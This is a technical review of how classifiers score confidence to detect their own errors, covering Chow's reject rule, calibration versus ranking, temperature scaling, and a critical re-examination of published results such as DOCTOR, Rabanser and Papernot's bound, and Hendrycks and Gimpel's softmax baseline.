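The optimal reject rule follows directly. Hjort set the cost of a correct decision at 0, of a wrong one at 1 and of "doubt" at $c$. Accepting the prediction for $x$ then has an expected cost of $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$, while rejecting it costs $c$. The cheaper choice is to accept when

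$$\max_k p_k(x) \ge 1 - c$$

This is Chow's rule. It picks the option with the lower expected cost for each input, so no other rule can have a lower average cost. Accepting the "cat" prediction at 0.705 has an expected cost of 0.295, so a user should reject it if a human check costs 0.2 and accept it if the check costs 0.4. With $K$ classes, the largest probability is never below $1/K$, so rejection cannot reduce the expected cost once $c$ exceeds $1 - 1/K$.

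Many users cannot assign a loss to rejection and instead want the lowest selective risk at a given coverage, say 70%. Let $A$ be the 70% of inputs most likely to be classified correctly, and $B$ any other 70%. Removing the inputs they share leaves two groups of equal size, and every input left in $A$ is at least as likely to be classified correctly as every input left in $B$. So the selective risk of $A$ is no higher than that of $B$. Franc, Prusa and Voracek, in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved this in general, along with the reverse case of the highest coverage at a given selective risk. Their theorems hold for any fixed classifier, including a bad one, provided that one ranks inputs by the true chance that this classifier is right.

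Suppose half of a classifier's inputs are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct prediction, and half are hard, with a 60% chance. A user who tolerates a selective risk of 20% can accept all the easy inputs and a random half of the hard ones, which gives a coverage of 75%. Each accepted hard input then has a 40% chance of being misclassified, twice the limit, because the limit applies to the average over all accepted inputs. The user has to choose among the hard inputs at random because they are all equally likely to be misclassified. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with the optimal rule for the continuous case and shows that arbitrary distributions require randomisation.

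In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) derived the same ranking from the two kinds of detection error, false alarms and misses. The best detector flags inputs that are relatively more common among errors than among correct predictions, which is equivalent to setting a threshold on the true probability of error. Ranking predictions by their true probability of being correct therefore gives the highest possible ROC curve and AUROC. Flagging every prediction whose true error probability exceeds the classifier's overall error rate minimises the sum of the false alarm and miss rates.

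In the example, the overall error rate is 25%, so the rule flags all the hard inputs. It catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 40% of the correct predictions. The AUROC is 0.70 even though every probability is exact, because a probability of 0.9 means that one in ten such predictions is wrong but does not identify which. Improving the AUROC would require more information about the inputs.

The result also holds only if all errors are equally serious. Suppose a missed tumour has a loss of 20 and a false alarm a loss of 1. A prediction of "healthy" at 95% then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, while "tumour" at 70% has an expected loss of 0.3, yet MSP ranks the "healthy" prediction as safer. In their general theorems, Franc and colleagues therefore rank inputs by expected loss, which equals one minus the probability of being correct only when every error has a loss of 1.

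### When the outputs are only estimates

Chow's rule does not need exact class probabilities to be optimal, although *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that it does, and that these are impossible to have in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, one only has to know whether a class has a probability above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. To work at every coverage, a score must put all inputs in the right order, but its values can be wrong. Franc and colleagues call such a score a proper uncertainty score.

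A softmax output can be wrong in two ways. The predicted class may not be the most probable one, and the probability attached to it may be too high or too low. Both matter only through the difference between $p_{\hat y}(x)$ and $\eta_{\hat y}(x)$, which a standard inequality limits:

$$|p_{\hat y}(x) - \eta_{\hat y}(x)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\eta(x)\,\|\,p(x))}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If it is 0.02, MSP is within 0.10 of the true chance of being correct. Granese and colleagues used a looser inequality that allows a difference of 0.40 in the same case. When every MSP is within 0.10 of the true chance, two predictions whose true chances differ by more than 0.20 are always ranked correctly, but closer pairs may be reversed.

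Ordinary training pushes the outputs towards the true probabilities. Most classifiers are trained to minimise the log loss, and Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProbabilityBench* that the expected log loss exceeds its lowest possible value by exactly the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the outputs. But this average can be low even if the two differ greatly on a few inputs, and low loss on the training data guarantees little about inputs from other sources.

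### Calibration does not imply a good ranking

The constant score of 90% in the earlier example was calibrated but useless for ranking. More generally, dividing the inputs into groups and using each group's accuracy as its score always gives calibrated scores, however crude the groups are. The easy and hard inputs show how much the grouping can matter to a user whose rejection cost is 0.3, which makes Chow's threshold 0.7.

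| Score for easy inputs | Score for hard inputs | Calibrated | AUROC | Average cost at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | yes | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | yes | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | no | 0.70 | 0.25 |

With either the constant score or the overconfident one, the user accepts every prediction. Moving the threshold to 0.985 reduces the loss from the overconfident score to 0.20, but no threshold helps with the constant one. If a score is calibrated, Chow's threshold is the best one for it, so the user does not have to search for another.

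Multicalibration is a stricter condition that requires calibration within each of many groups of inputs. The constant score fails it if easy and hard inputs are among the groups, since their accuracies are 90% and 60%. Rabanser and Papernot, in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, connect this to a practical test based on work by Gollakota and colleagues. The test is to train a second model to predict the classifier's loss on each input. If this model predicts the loss better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence lacks some available information about errors. A direct estimate of multicalibration error is harder to interpret, because it takes the largest deviation over many groups, and some group will deviate by chance. Dai and colleagues found that in two of their three simulated tasks the estimate was above zero even for the exact class probabilities.

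### Other scores from the same output

MSP uses only one of the $K$ outputs. The other common scores use more of them, or use the logits. The table compares two hypothetical three-class predictions. Prediction A has probabilities of 0.52, 0.46 and 0.02, and prediction B has 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22.

| Score | Formula | A | B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.52 | 0.56 | B |
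| Top-two margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.06 | 0.34 | B |
| Entropy (low means confident) | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | 0.78 | 0.99 | A |
| Sum of squares | $g = \sum_k p_k^2$ | 0.48 | 0.41 | A |

Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest probabilities. If the probabilities are exact, B is more likely to be correct, but entropy and the sum of squares both rank A as more certain. They do so because A gives one class a probability near zero, which does not help when the other two are nearly equal. An alternative score can therefore beat MSP only when the softmax outputs are wrong in a way that can be detected from the other probabilities.

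The maximum logit, $\max_k z_k$, is missing from the table because probabilities do not determine it: adding 10 to every logit raises it by 10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is related to MSP by

$$\ln(\max_k p_k) = \max_k z_k - \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

so the maximum logit keeps information about the overall level of the logits that softmax discards. The theory of the ideal case gives no reason to expect this level to predict errors, though in a trained network it may.

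With two classes, the margin, entropy and the sum of squared probabilities all rank inputs by confidence in the same order as MSP. If $m$ is the larger probability, the sum of squares is $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, which increases as $m$ goes from 0.5 to 1, while entropy decreases. The maximum logit can rank inputs differently. For example, logits of 5 and 4 have a higher maximum than logits of 1 and −1, but their MSP is lower (0.73 versus 0.88).

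DOCTOR, the method of Granese and colleagues, has two forms. The first flags a prediction when $(1-g)/g$ exceeds a threshold, where $g$ is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the softmax outputs match. The second uses $(1-m)/m$ instead, where $m$ is now the MSP for any number of classes. This second form is equivalent to thresholding the MSP, since $(1-m)/m$ falls whenever $m$ rises.

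The two must therefore have the same AUROC, but on the CIFAR-10 images the paper reports 68.5% for the second form and 93.8% for MSP. This is probably because the AUROC was computed from evenly spaced thresholds. Most confident predictions have a ratio close to zero, so they fall between the same two thresholds and count as tied. In the paper's appendix, going from 10 to 10,000 thresholds raised the first form's AUROC from 69.8% to 93.7% and that of MSP from 75.7% to 93.9%.

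This makes small differences in the main results hard to trust. Using softmax outputs alone, DOCTOR's first form scored 94% against 93.8% for MSP on CIFAR-10, 87% against 86.9% on CIFAR-100, and the same as MSP on two other image sets. On IMDb film reviews, it scored 84.4% against 83.7%, although the two methods must produce identical rankings there because the reviews have only two classes, positive and negative. DOCTOR did better when it also shifted each input slightly along the network's gradient, reaching 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and 88.2% on CIFAR-100. That version needs access to the network's internals, and Granese and colleagues reported the settings that gave favourable results on average across the datasets, without using separate validation data.

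### Temperature scaling and the order of predictions

Temperature scaling, the most widely used fix for miscalibrated networks, divides all logits by a constant $T$ before softmax. A $T$ above 1 makes the network less confident. The predicted class never changes, and people often claim that the ranking of inputs by MSP does not change either.

The claim is true for two classes, where MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits. For more classes, the MSP $m_T$ at temperature $T$ satisfies

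$$\frac{1}{m_T} - 1 = \sum_{j \ne \hat y} e^{-(z_{\hat y} - z_j)/T}$$

The sum runs over all the rival classes, and $T$ controls how much the distant ones count.

| Logits | MSP at $T=1$ | MSP at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.576 |
| 1.2, 0, −10 | 0.769 | 0.644 |

The first input has two competing classes, each with a logit 2 below that of the predicted class. The second has one competing class only 1.2 below and another so far below that its effect is negligible. At $T = 1$, the closer competitor gives the second input the lower predicted-class probability. Above $T \approx 1.15$, the first input has the lower probability because its two competitors together have a larger effect than the second input's one close competitor.

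The limits explain what temperature does to the ranking. When $T$ is very small, only the nearest rival matters, and MSP ranks inputs by the gap between the two largest logits. When $T$ is very large, MSP is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\hat y} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit, so it ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the average. Temperature scaling thus moves between two different scores. The value of $T$ that gives the best calibration need not give the best ranking.

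Rabanser and Papernot give a similar example of a reversal but argue that reversals affect only a "vanishingly small subset" of inputs, because two inputs have equal MSP only at isolated temperatures. This argument fails because, although the tie in the example occurs at a single temperature, the order is reversed at every temperature above it. Changing the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=2$ can reverse every pair with a crossing point between the two values, and theory does not determine how many such pairs a real network produces.

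Published findings on calibration and ranking conflict. According to Rabanser and Papernot, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argued that calibration can make a classifier worse at abstaining, while Galil and colleagues (2023) found that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction. Both are possible, since a reordering can go either way, and "calibration" covers methods with different effects:

- Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases, so it cannot reverse two predictions, though it can create ties.
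- Histogram binning gives all scores within an interval the same value, which destroys the order within the interval.
- Vector scaling adjusts the logits of each class separately, which can reorder inputs and even change the predicted class.

Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which binning and vector scaling consistently lowered AUROC. In their own tests on CIFAR-100, with three networks of different sizes, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left excess AURC nearly unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this to better ordering, but averaging also changes the predictions, and excess AURC depends partly on accuracy. The comparison is cleaner for temperature scaling because the correctness labels stay the same.

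### Why classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking

If a classifier with accuracy $a$ ranked its predictions perfectly, its accepted predictions would all be correct up to a coverage of $a$. Beyond that, their accuracy would be $a$ divided by the coverage. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this curve the selective-classification gap; its area over all coverages is the excess AURC. They set out to bound the gap by a sum of contributions from separate sources.

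| Source | Term in the bound |
|---|---|
| Label noise | average of $1 - \max_k \eta_k$ over accepted inputs |
| Model limits | average of $\lvert\eta_{\hat y} - \eta\rvert$ over accepted inputs |
| Ranking error | accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs |
| Sampling noise | a constant times $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ |
| Shift and imperfect training | a remainder |

The bound on the measured gap holds with probability $1-\delta$ on $n$ test inputs. The formulas are for two classes, 0 and 1, and $\eta$ without a subscript is the true probability of class 1.

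The term for model limits does not measure those limits. When the classifier predicts class 1, $\eta_{\hat y}$ equals $\eta$, so the term is zero even if the prediction is bad. When it predicts class 0, the term is $|1 - 2\eta|$. For an input with $\eta = 0.1$, class 0 is the best possible prediction, but the term is 0.8.

The bound fails as printed. If $\eta = 0.1$ everywhere, a classifier that always predicts class 1 has accuracy 0.1. A perfect ranking at 10% coverage would accept only correct predictions, so the gap is 0.9. The label noise is 0.1 and the other two main terms are zero, so the bound is 0.1. The proof in the appendix has two errors. It drops a non-negative quantity from the gap without accounting for it. The noise and model terms are also supposed to come from the average difference between the chance of being correct and actual correctness, but that average is always zero.

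The decomposition can be repaired. Let $A$ be the accepted inputs and $A^*$ the equally large set with the highest true chance of a correct prediction. Adding and subtracting the same averages gives an exact equation for the selective risk:

$$E[1-\eta_{\hat y} \mid A] = E[1 - \max_k \eta_k \mid A^*] + E[\max_k \eta_k - \eta_{\hat y} \mid A^*] + \big(E[\eta_{\hat y} \mid A^*] - E[\eta_{\hat y} \mid A]\big)$$

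The three parts are label noise, the error added by not predicting the most probable class, and ranking error. At coverages up to $a$, the gap equals the selective risk. In the failed example, the parts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0, which add up to the expected 0.9. In the example with easy and hard inputs, they are 0.10, 0 and 0.15 if the score is constant, coverage is 50% and the classifier always picks the most probable class. A better score could remove the ranking error of 0.15, but removing the label noise of 0.10 would require better inputs.

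Rabanser and Papernot's experiments do not depend on the faulty bound. On artificial points from two interlocking crescents, the gap grew when they made the crescents overlap more and when they used a simpler classifier. On CIFAR images, they used disagreement between human labellers as a stand-in for label noise, and accuracy at a given coverage was lower on the images with more disagreement. The gap also widened on artificially corrupted images and on cancer-detection data from a different hospital than the training data. But the sources are hard to separate on real data. Images that divide human labellers are probably harder for the network too, and a larger network can improve both the predictions and their ranking, as Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge.

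### Tests with known true probabilities

A normal test set has only one label per input, so we can't tell from it whether a prediction had a 60% or a 95% chance of being correct. Comparing MSP with the true probability for each input requires artificial data. Granese and colleagues drew 10,000 points from two round Gaussian clouds, one for each class, centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1). They trained a small network on 6,700 points, tested it on the other 3,300, and repeated this for eight random splits.

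For such clouds, the true probability depends only on a point's position along the line through the two centres. If a network finds this direction and the midpoint between the clouds, its MSP will rank predictions in the same order as the true probability, however overconfident the network is. With a standard deviation of 2, the trained networks reached 82% accuracy, where the best possible was 83%. But their MSP ranked predictions noticeably less well than the true probability of error did, with an AUROC of 70% against 76%.

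The figures do not match the described data, though. The best possible accuracy for two such clouds is 76% at a standard deviation of 2 and 64% at 4, but the paper reports 83% and 78%. At a standard deviation of 4, it also reports an AUROC of 78% for both forms of DOCTOR and 70% for MSP, and attributes the difference to MSP discarding useful information. But with two classes MSP discards nothing, because the larger probability determines the smaller one. The test is therefore no evidence that DOCTOR is better than MSP, and only weak evidence of how much ranking quality a trained network loses.

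In the same setting, Granese and colleagues tested a badly placed threshold, which flagged only predictions that were more likely wrong than right. It caught 26% of the errors and wrongly flagged 6% of the correct predictions. An optimal two-class classifier never makes a prediction that is more likely wrong than right, so this threshold would catch none of its errors.

Dai and colleagues built a larger test for language models. They simulated peer review, corporate loan defaults and audits for hidden messages, and described each case in a short memo that omitted some of the facts that determine the outcome. Because they defined the simulation, they could calculate the exact probability of each outcome given the memo. One company had a 12.3% probability of default, so a prediction of "no default" had an 87.7% chance of being correct, whether or not that company went on to default. They tested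 eight general language models and eight specialised "decision models", with 25 labelled memos for each test case. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities in peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 in the other two tasks.

The main measure in the simulations is the KL divergence, which concerns the probabilities themselves rather than how they rank inputs. A small divergence limits how badly MSP can misjudge the chance of being correct. A large one does not imply a bad ranking, since scores of 0.99 for easy inputs and 0.98 for hard ones still rank them correctly. The simulations can also be used to check estimates of label noise. In those of peer review and credit risk, a common method based on each case's nearest neighbours often overestimated the lowest achievable error rate even with 4,000 samples. On real data, such an estimate could lead a developer to blame label noise for errors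 that a better classifier would avoid.

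## The 2016 experiments that set the baseline

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well a real network's predicted-class probability ranks its errors, a question that theory does not settle. They trained and tested nine small classifiers of images and text. Much larger networks have since replaced these.

### Procedure and tasks

For each task, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier in the usual way and ran it on a labeled test set. They recorded the predicted-class probability for each sample, grouped the samples by whether the prediction was correct, and computed AUROC and both versions of AUPR from the two groups of probabilities.

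Three of the tasks used images. MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a plain network with three layers of 256 units to classify them. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. For these, they trained a wide residual network, a deeper design suited to images.

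The other six classifiers used text. The IMDB classifier judged whether a film review was positive or negative. It averaged the vectors for the review's words, which discarded their order, and applied a single linear layer. Three classifiers sorted documents by topic. One used posts from 15 internet newsgroups, and the other two used Reuters news stories on 6 and 40 topics. Hendrycks and Gimpel held back another 5, 2 and 12 topics from these collections to serve as foreign inputs. The last two classifiers labelled the part of speech of each word, one in Wall Street Journal articles and one in tweets. The tweet tagger learned from only 1,000 labelled tweets, although its word vectors came from 56 million tweets.

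All the results are percentages, and the chance level for AUROC is 50.

| Task | Test error | AUROC | AUPR for errors | Chance level of AUPR | Mean probability on wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.69 | 97 | 48 | 1.7 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4.96 | 93 | 43 | 5 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.7 | 87 | 62 | 21 | 66 |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9 | 82 | 36 | 12 | 74 |
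| 15 newsgroups | 7.31 | 89 | 42 | 7.3 | 53 |
| Reuters, 6 subjects | 2.53 | 89 | 35 | 2.5 | 77 |
| Reuters, 40 subjects | 7.55 | 91 | 45 | 7.6 | 62 |
| Wall Street Journal tagging | 3.68 | 96 | 51 | 3.7 | 71 |
| Twitter tagging | 12.59 | 89 | 53 | 13 | 69 |

The predicted-class probability ranked errors far better than chance on every task. In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel rated an AUROC above 90% as excellent and one between 80% and 90% as good, though they called this rough scale debatable. By this scale, four of the nine results are excellent and five are good.

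They noted that the scores for images got worse as the classifier's error rate rose. This is true of AUROC, but AUPR for errors is highest on CIFAR-100, where errors are most common. The pattern does not hold for text. The classifier for 6 Reuters subjects made a third as many errors as the one for 40 subjects, yet its AUROC was slightly lower. The data, the number of classes and often the network change from row to row, so the table cannot show what makes errors easy to detect.

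### How confident the wrong predictions were

Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that the predicted-class probability is misleading as a statement of confidence, even though it ranks errors well. Their evidence is the mean probabilities on wrong predictions, which range from 53% to 86%. These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on one in ten of its predictions at 90%, and those errors have an average probability of 90%. The averages also depend on the number of classes. The predicted class always has a probability of at least 50% when there are two classes, as in the IMDB task, but it can be as low as 7% with 15 newsgroups.

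A better test is to compare the average probability over all predictions with the accuracy. notebook.community's *MNIST Softmax Stats*, a notebook with code for the digit experiment, has the numbers for this, and its results match those in the first version of the paper. The probability averaged 99.8% on correct predictions and 84.8% on wrong ones. Over all 10,000 test images it averaged 99.53%, which implies about 47 errors. The network made 148, so it was overconfident.

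The same numbers show how much of the 84.8% is due to overconfidence. Let $m$ be the predicted-class probability. If the network were calibrated, a prediction would be wrong with probability $1-m$, so the average of $m$ over the errors would be

$$\frac{E[m(1-m)]}{E[1-m]}$$

With the mean and standard deviation in the notebook, this comes to 69%. So a calibrated network with the same spread of probabilities would also have assigned fairly high probabilities to its wrong predictions, though lower than the real network did.

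The notebook also shows that the network made almost no errors on its training images by the end of training. The experiments therefore needed held-out images to measure how confident the network is when it is wrong.

### An AUROC of 97% with an AUPR of 48%

On MNIST, the predicted-class probability seems both excellent and mediocre at predicting errors, because correct predictions far outnumber errors. The classifier made 169 errors and 9,831 correct predictions. An AUROC of 97% means that, on average, 3% of the correct predictions have a lower probability than a given error. That 3% is about 295 predictions, which is more than the total number of errors.

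More than one full ranking would match both percentages. The example below uses a hypothetical one, in which a person checks the predictions from least to most confident.

| Predictions checked | Errors found | Correct predictions checked | Share of errors found | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 68 | 37 | 40% | 0.4% | 65% |
| 198 | 101 | 97 | 60% | 1% | 51% |
| 639 | 152 | 487 | 90% | 5% | 24% |
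| 2,134 | 167 | 1,967 | 99% | 20% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 169 | 9,831 | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |

If the errors are spread evenly between successive rows, the AUROC is 97% and the AUPR is 48%. Checking 639 predictions finds 90% of the errors at a false positive rate of only 5%, so the AUROC is high. But 487 of those 639 predictions were correct, which lowers the precision and therefore the AUPR.

AUPR is sensitive to unnecessary checks, but this does not make it the better measure in general. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rejects the widespread claim that it is superior whenever one class is rare, and adds that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more frequent. The rows of the table are more useful than AUROC or AUPR for deciding how many digits to check. Finding 152 errors takes 639 checks, whereas a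 random sample of 639 images would contain only about 11 errors.

### What the experiments can and cannot show

The results on the nine tasks show that the predicted-class probability contains information about errors in quite different kinds of classifier. They provide little evidence of how good it is compared with other scores, because the paper tested no other score designed to predict errors. The only alternative it mentions for this purpose is the divergence of the softmax outputs from a uniform distribution, which gave much the same results. This is unsurprising, since the divergence is a constant minus the entropy of the same outputs. In the digit notebook, the divergence had an AUROC of 97.82% and an AUPR for errors of 45.4%, compared with 97.83% and 43.9% for the predicted-class probability.

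Each row also describes a single trained classifier, so it does not show how much the result would vary between classifiers. The first version of the paper, from October 2016, gives some idea of that variation. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a narrower network for the photographs in that version and trained it for 31 passes through the data instead of 50.

| Task | Test error, first version | Test error, later version | AUROC, first | AUROC, later | AUPR for errors, first | AUPR for errors, later |
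|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.48 | 1.69 | 98 | 97 | 44 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.77 | 4.96 | 93 | 93 | 46 | 43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.1 | 20.7 | 86 | 87 | 64 | 62 |

AUROC for predicting errors barely changed between the two versions. On CIFAR-100 it rose, while AUPR fell because the better network made fewer errors, which lowered AUPR's chance level. Detection of foreign inputs changed much more. AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from random noise rose from 84% to 97%, and the average predicted-class probability on noise fell from 98% to 77%. Two versions are too few to measure the variation, but they suggest that the error-prediction results were not due to chance in a single network.

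Hendrycks and Gimpel tested error prediction only on samples from the same source as the training data. They also ran the newspaper tagger on tweets and blog posts, but only to see whether its probabilities could distinguish these words from newspaper text, not whether they could identify wrong tags. The experiments therefore do not show how well the baseline predicts errors under distribution shift, although the paper opens with the danger that classifiers fail without warning in that situation.

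Hendrycks and Gimpel used speech recognition only to test the detection of foreign inputs. The recogniser produced a sequence of phones, and they measured its mistakes by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the output into the correct sequence. A sequence can be slightly or badly wrong, so it has no single correctness label. They could have labelled each phone separately, as Williams and Renals had done in 1997.

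Hendrycks and Gimpel had a second speech network, which classified the phone in the middle of a short stretch of audio, so each prediction was either right or wrong. They used it to test an addition called the abnormality module. To build the module, they first trained a classifier together with a decoder that reconstructs the input. They then froze both and trained further layers to tell clean training examples from deliberately distorted ones. The module detected foreign inputs better than the predicted-class probability did, with an average AUROC of 97% against 80% for speech and 100% against 93% for digits. They did not report whether the module could predict errors.

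The speech results give a reason to doubt that detecting noisy audio can predict the network's errors. The network misclassified 29.69% of the audio frames in the ordinary test set and 30.43% of those with background noise. Even if a detector flagged every noisy frame and no clean ones, the network would have classified about 70% of the flagged frames correctly, almost the same share as among clean frames.

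Hendrycks and Gimpel advised later researchers to compare each new method with the softmax probability of their own classifier, rather than tie their tests to the networks or numbers in these experiments. They also recommended testing on several kinds of data, because results on images may not carry over to text. They asked researchers to report the classifier's accuracy alongside AUROC and AUPR, since a classifier that is always wrong has a perfect AUPR for errors. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the maximum softmax probability as a general-purpose baseline that was not easy to beat.

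### A small replication on CIFAR-10

One of their suggestions for detecting foreign inputs was to measure how far an input lies from other examples of its predicted class. *ShiftGuard* used a simple version of this idea to detect errors, again on CIFAR-10 but with a different network, a ResNet-18 trained on 45,000 images. The network misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images.

The distance score measured how far a new image's 512 network features were from the average for its predicted class, after scaling each feature by its usual spread. The class averages came from correctly classified images in a separate set of 1,000. A logistic regression, fitted on another 1,000 images, combined the signals into an estimated probability of error.

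| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions | Among the 8,000 most trusted | Among the 9,000 most trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted-class probability | 0.9230 | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy | 0.9233 | 8 | 98 | 281 |
| Feature distance | 0.8224 | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| Probability and entropy | 0.9235 | 8 | 99 | 282 |
| All three | 0.8814 | 34 | 171 | 286 |

The AUROC of the predicted-class probability was close to the 93% from 2016, even though the network was different and less accurate. Rejecting the 1,000 least confident predictions removed 425 of the 708 errors, along with 575 correct predictions.

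Entropy ranked the images almost exactly as the predicted-class probability did, with a rank correlation that rounded to 1.000. Resampling the test images gave a 95% interval for their difference in AUROC of −0.00002 to 0.00067, so the data do not show that either is better.

Errors were on average farther from their class average than correct predictions were, so feature distance did contain some information. But adding it to the other two signals lowered AUROC by 0.042 (95% interval 0.035 to 0.049). The combination did worse mostly among the most trusted predictions, and the difference had almost disappeared once 9,000 predictions were accepted.

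*ShiftGuard* suggests that distance changed the ranking of the confident predictions, whose probabilities are all close to 1, and the fitted weights support this. Suppose one prediction has a probability of almost exactly 100% and another 99.9%, with the remainder on a single rival class. The second prediction's lower probability and higher entropy raise its log-odds of error by about 0.07. A difference of one standard deviation in distance changes the log-odds by 0.59, almost nine times as much. The combined score therefore depends mostly on distance for these predictions, even though confidence is the better guide there. Using the logarithm of $1-m$ instead of $m$ in the regression might avoid the problem, but the experiment did not test this. It also used a single training run and a deliberately simple distance that ignores correlations between features, so its result does not rule out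 better distance scores.

The extra signal also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. *ShiftGuard* used labelled images to choose thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, keep the selective risk below 5% on new images from the same source. With 1,000 labelled images, the system could accept 84.8% of the test images using the predicted-class probability, 80.6% using all three signals, and 62.0% using distance alone. With only 250, it could still accept 70.8% using the predicted-class probability, but neither score that used distance could provide the guarantee. The statistical test was strict because it covered 315 possible rules at once. To pass, a threshold had to accept at least 171 labelled images even if none were errors, and each accepted error raised that number, so with 250 labelled images a few confident errors were enough to rule a score out.

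## Experiments with separately trained error predictors

The predicted-class probability (MSP) is one number from the last step of a network's computation. A second model can take more of that computation as input and learn from labelled examples which patterns accompany errors. Researchers have built such models in several ways since 2018, and most report that their models predict errors better than MSP.

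### The recipe and the shortage of errors

The recipe has three steps:

1. Run the trained classifier on labelled inputs and record what the second model will read, such as the softmax outputs, the logits, or the activations (the numbers that the network's inner layers compute).
2. Mark each prediction 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Fit a second model that predicts the mark from the record.

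For a new input, the second model's output is the confidence score. The classifier doesn't change, so one can compare the second model with MSP on the same correctness labels.

The idea of training a separate error predictor is older than deep networks. In *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022) trace it to work from 1995 and 1996 on predicting when a classifier will make a mistake. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) mention a similar method from 2004 for machine translation.

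The main difficulty in training an error predictor is finding enough errors to learn from. A classifier that fits its training set makes few errors on it. The 2016 digit network, for example, made almost none on its training images by the end of training. Its outputs on those images are also more confident than on new ones, so an error predictor trained on them learns from examples that differ from those it is used on. Held-out data contain errors like those the classifier makes on new data, but labelled examples set aside for the error predictor cannot be used to train the classifier.

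Whether the training images or the held-out images contain more errors depends on how well the classifier generalises. Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network classified 95.56% of its training images correctly but only 65.96% of held-out images. If 5,000 of the 50,000 images were held out, they would contain about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as the 2,000 among the other 45,000. On MNIST, accuracy was above 97% on both sets, so a held-out tenth of the 60,000 digits would contain fewer than 180 errors.

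### Reading intermediate layers

In *Predicting the Accuracy of Neural Networks from Final and Intermediate Layer Outputs*, DeChant, Han and Lipson (2019) trained a "meta" network to predict whether a "base" network would be right. The meta network took as input either the base network's final output or the output of one intermediate layer. Its accuracy was between 65% and 85% across a wide range of tasks and base networks.

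Whether 65% accuracy is good depends on how often the base network was wrong. If half of its predictions were errors, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so 65% would be a clear improvement. If 15% were errors, a meta network that always answered "correct" would reach 85%.

The result shows that intermediate layers contain information about errors, but not that this information is missing from the softmax outputs. In a plain network, each layer computes its output only from the layer before, so any information MSP carries about errors must already be present in every earlier layer. Showing that an intermediate layer adds information would require comparing the meta network with MSP on the same predictions, using a measure such as AUROC.

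### Trust Score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, replaced the second network with a comparison of distances. Their Trust Score needs labelled examples, usually the training set, but no correctness labels, so the shortage of errors matters less. It works in two steps. The first removes outliers by discarding, within each class, a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples that lie in the sparsest regions. The second measures how far the new input $x$ is from the remaining examples of each class and computes

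$$\xi(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph as a cat. If the nearest cat in the training set is at distance 4 and the nearest example of any other class is a dog at distance 2, the Trust Score is 2/4, or 0.5. A score below 1 means that a nearest-neighbour classifier would have chosen a different class. A score of 2 means that the input is twice as close to the predicted class as to the nearest other class, as *MACEst* (2021) explains. Because the score is a ratio, distances of 1 and 2 give the same score as distances of 100 and 200. A high score therefore doesn't show that the input is close to familiar examples, although *MACEst* infers that it does.

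Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a sufficiently high Trust Score means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier, and a sufficiently low one means that it disagrees. The proof assumes that an input clearly closer to one class than to another is more likely to belong to the closer one. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and the rest of the proof shows that a finite sample is enough to estimate the distances. The guarantee does not cover all errors, because the best possible classifier can also be wrong. In the earlier example, 60% of people who draw the smudged stroke mean a 1, so even the best possible classifier is wrong about it 40% of the time, however high the Trust Score.

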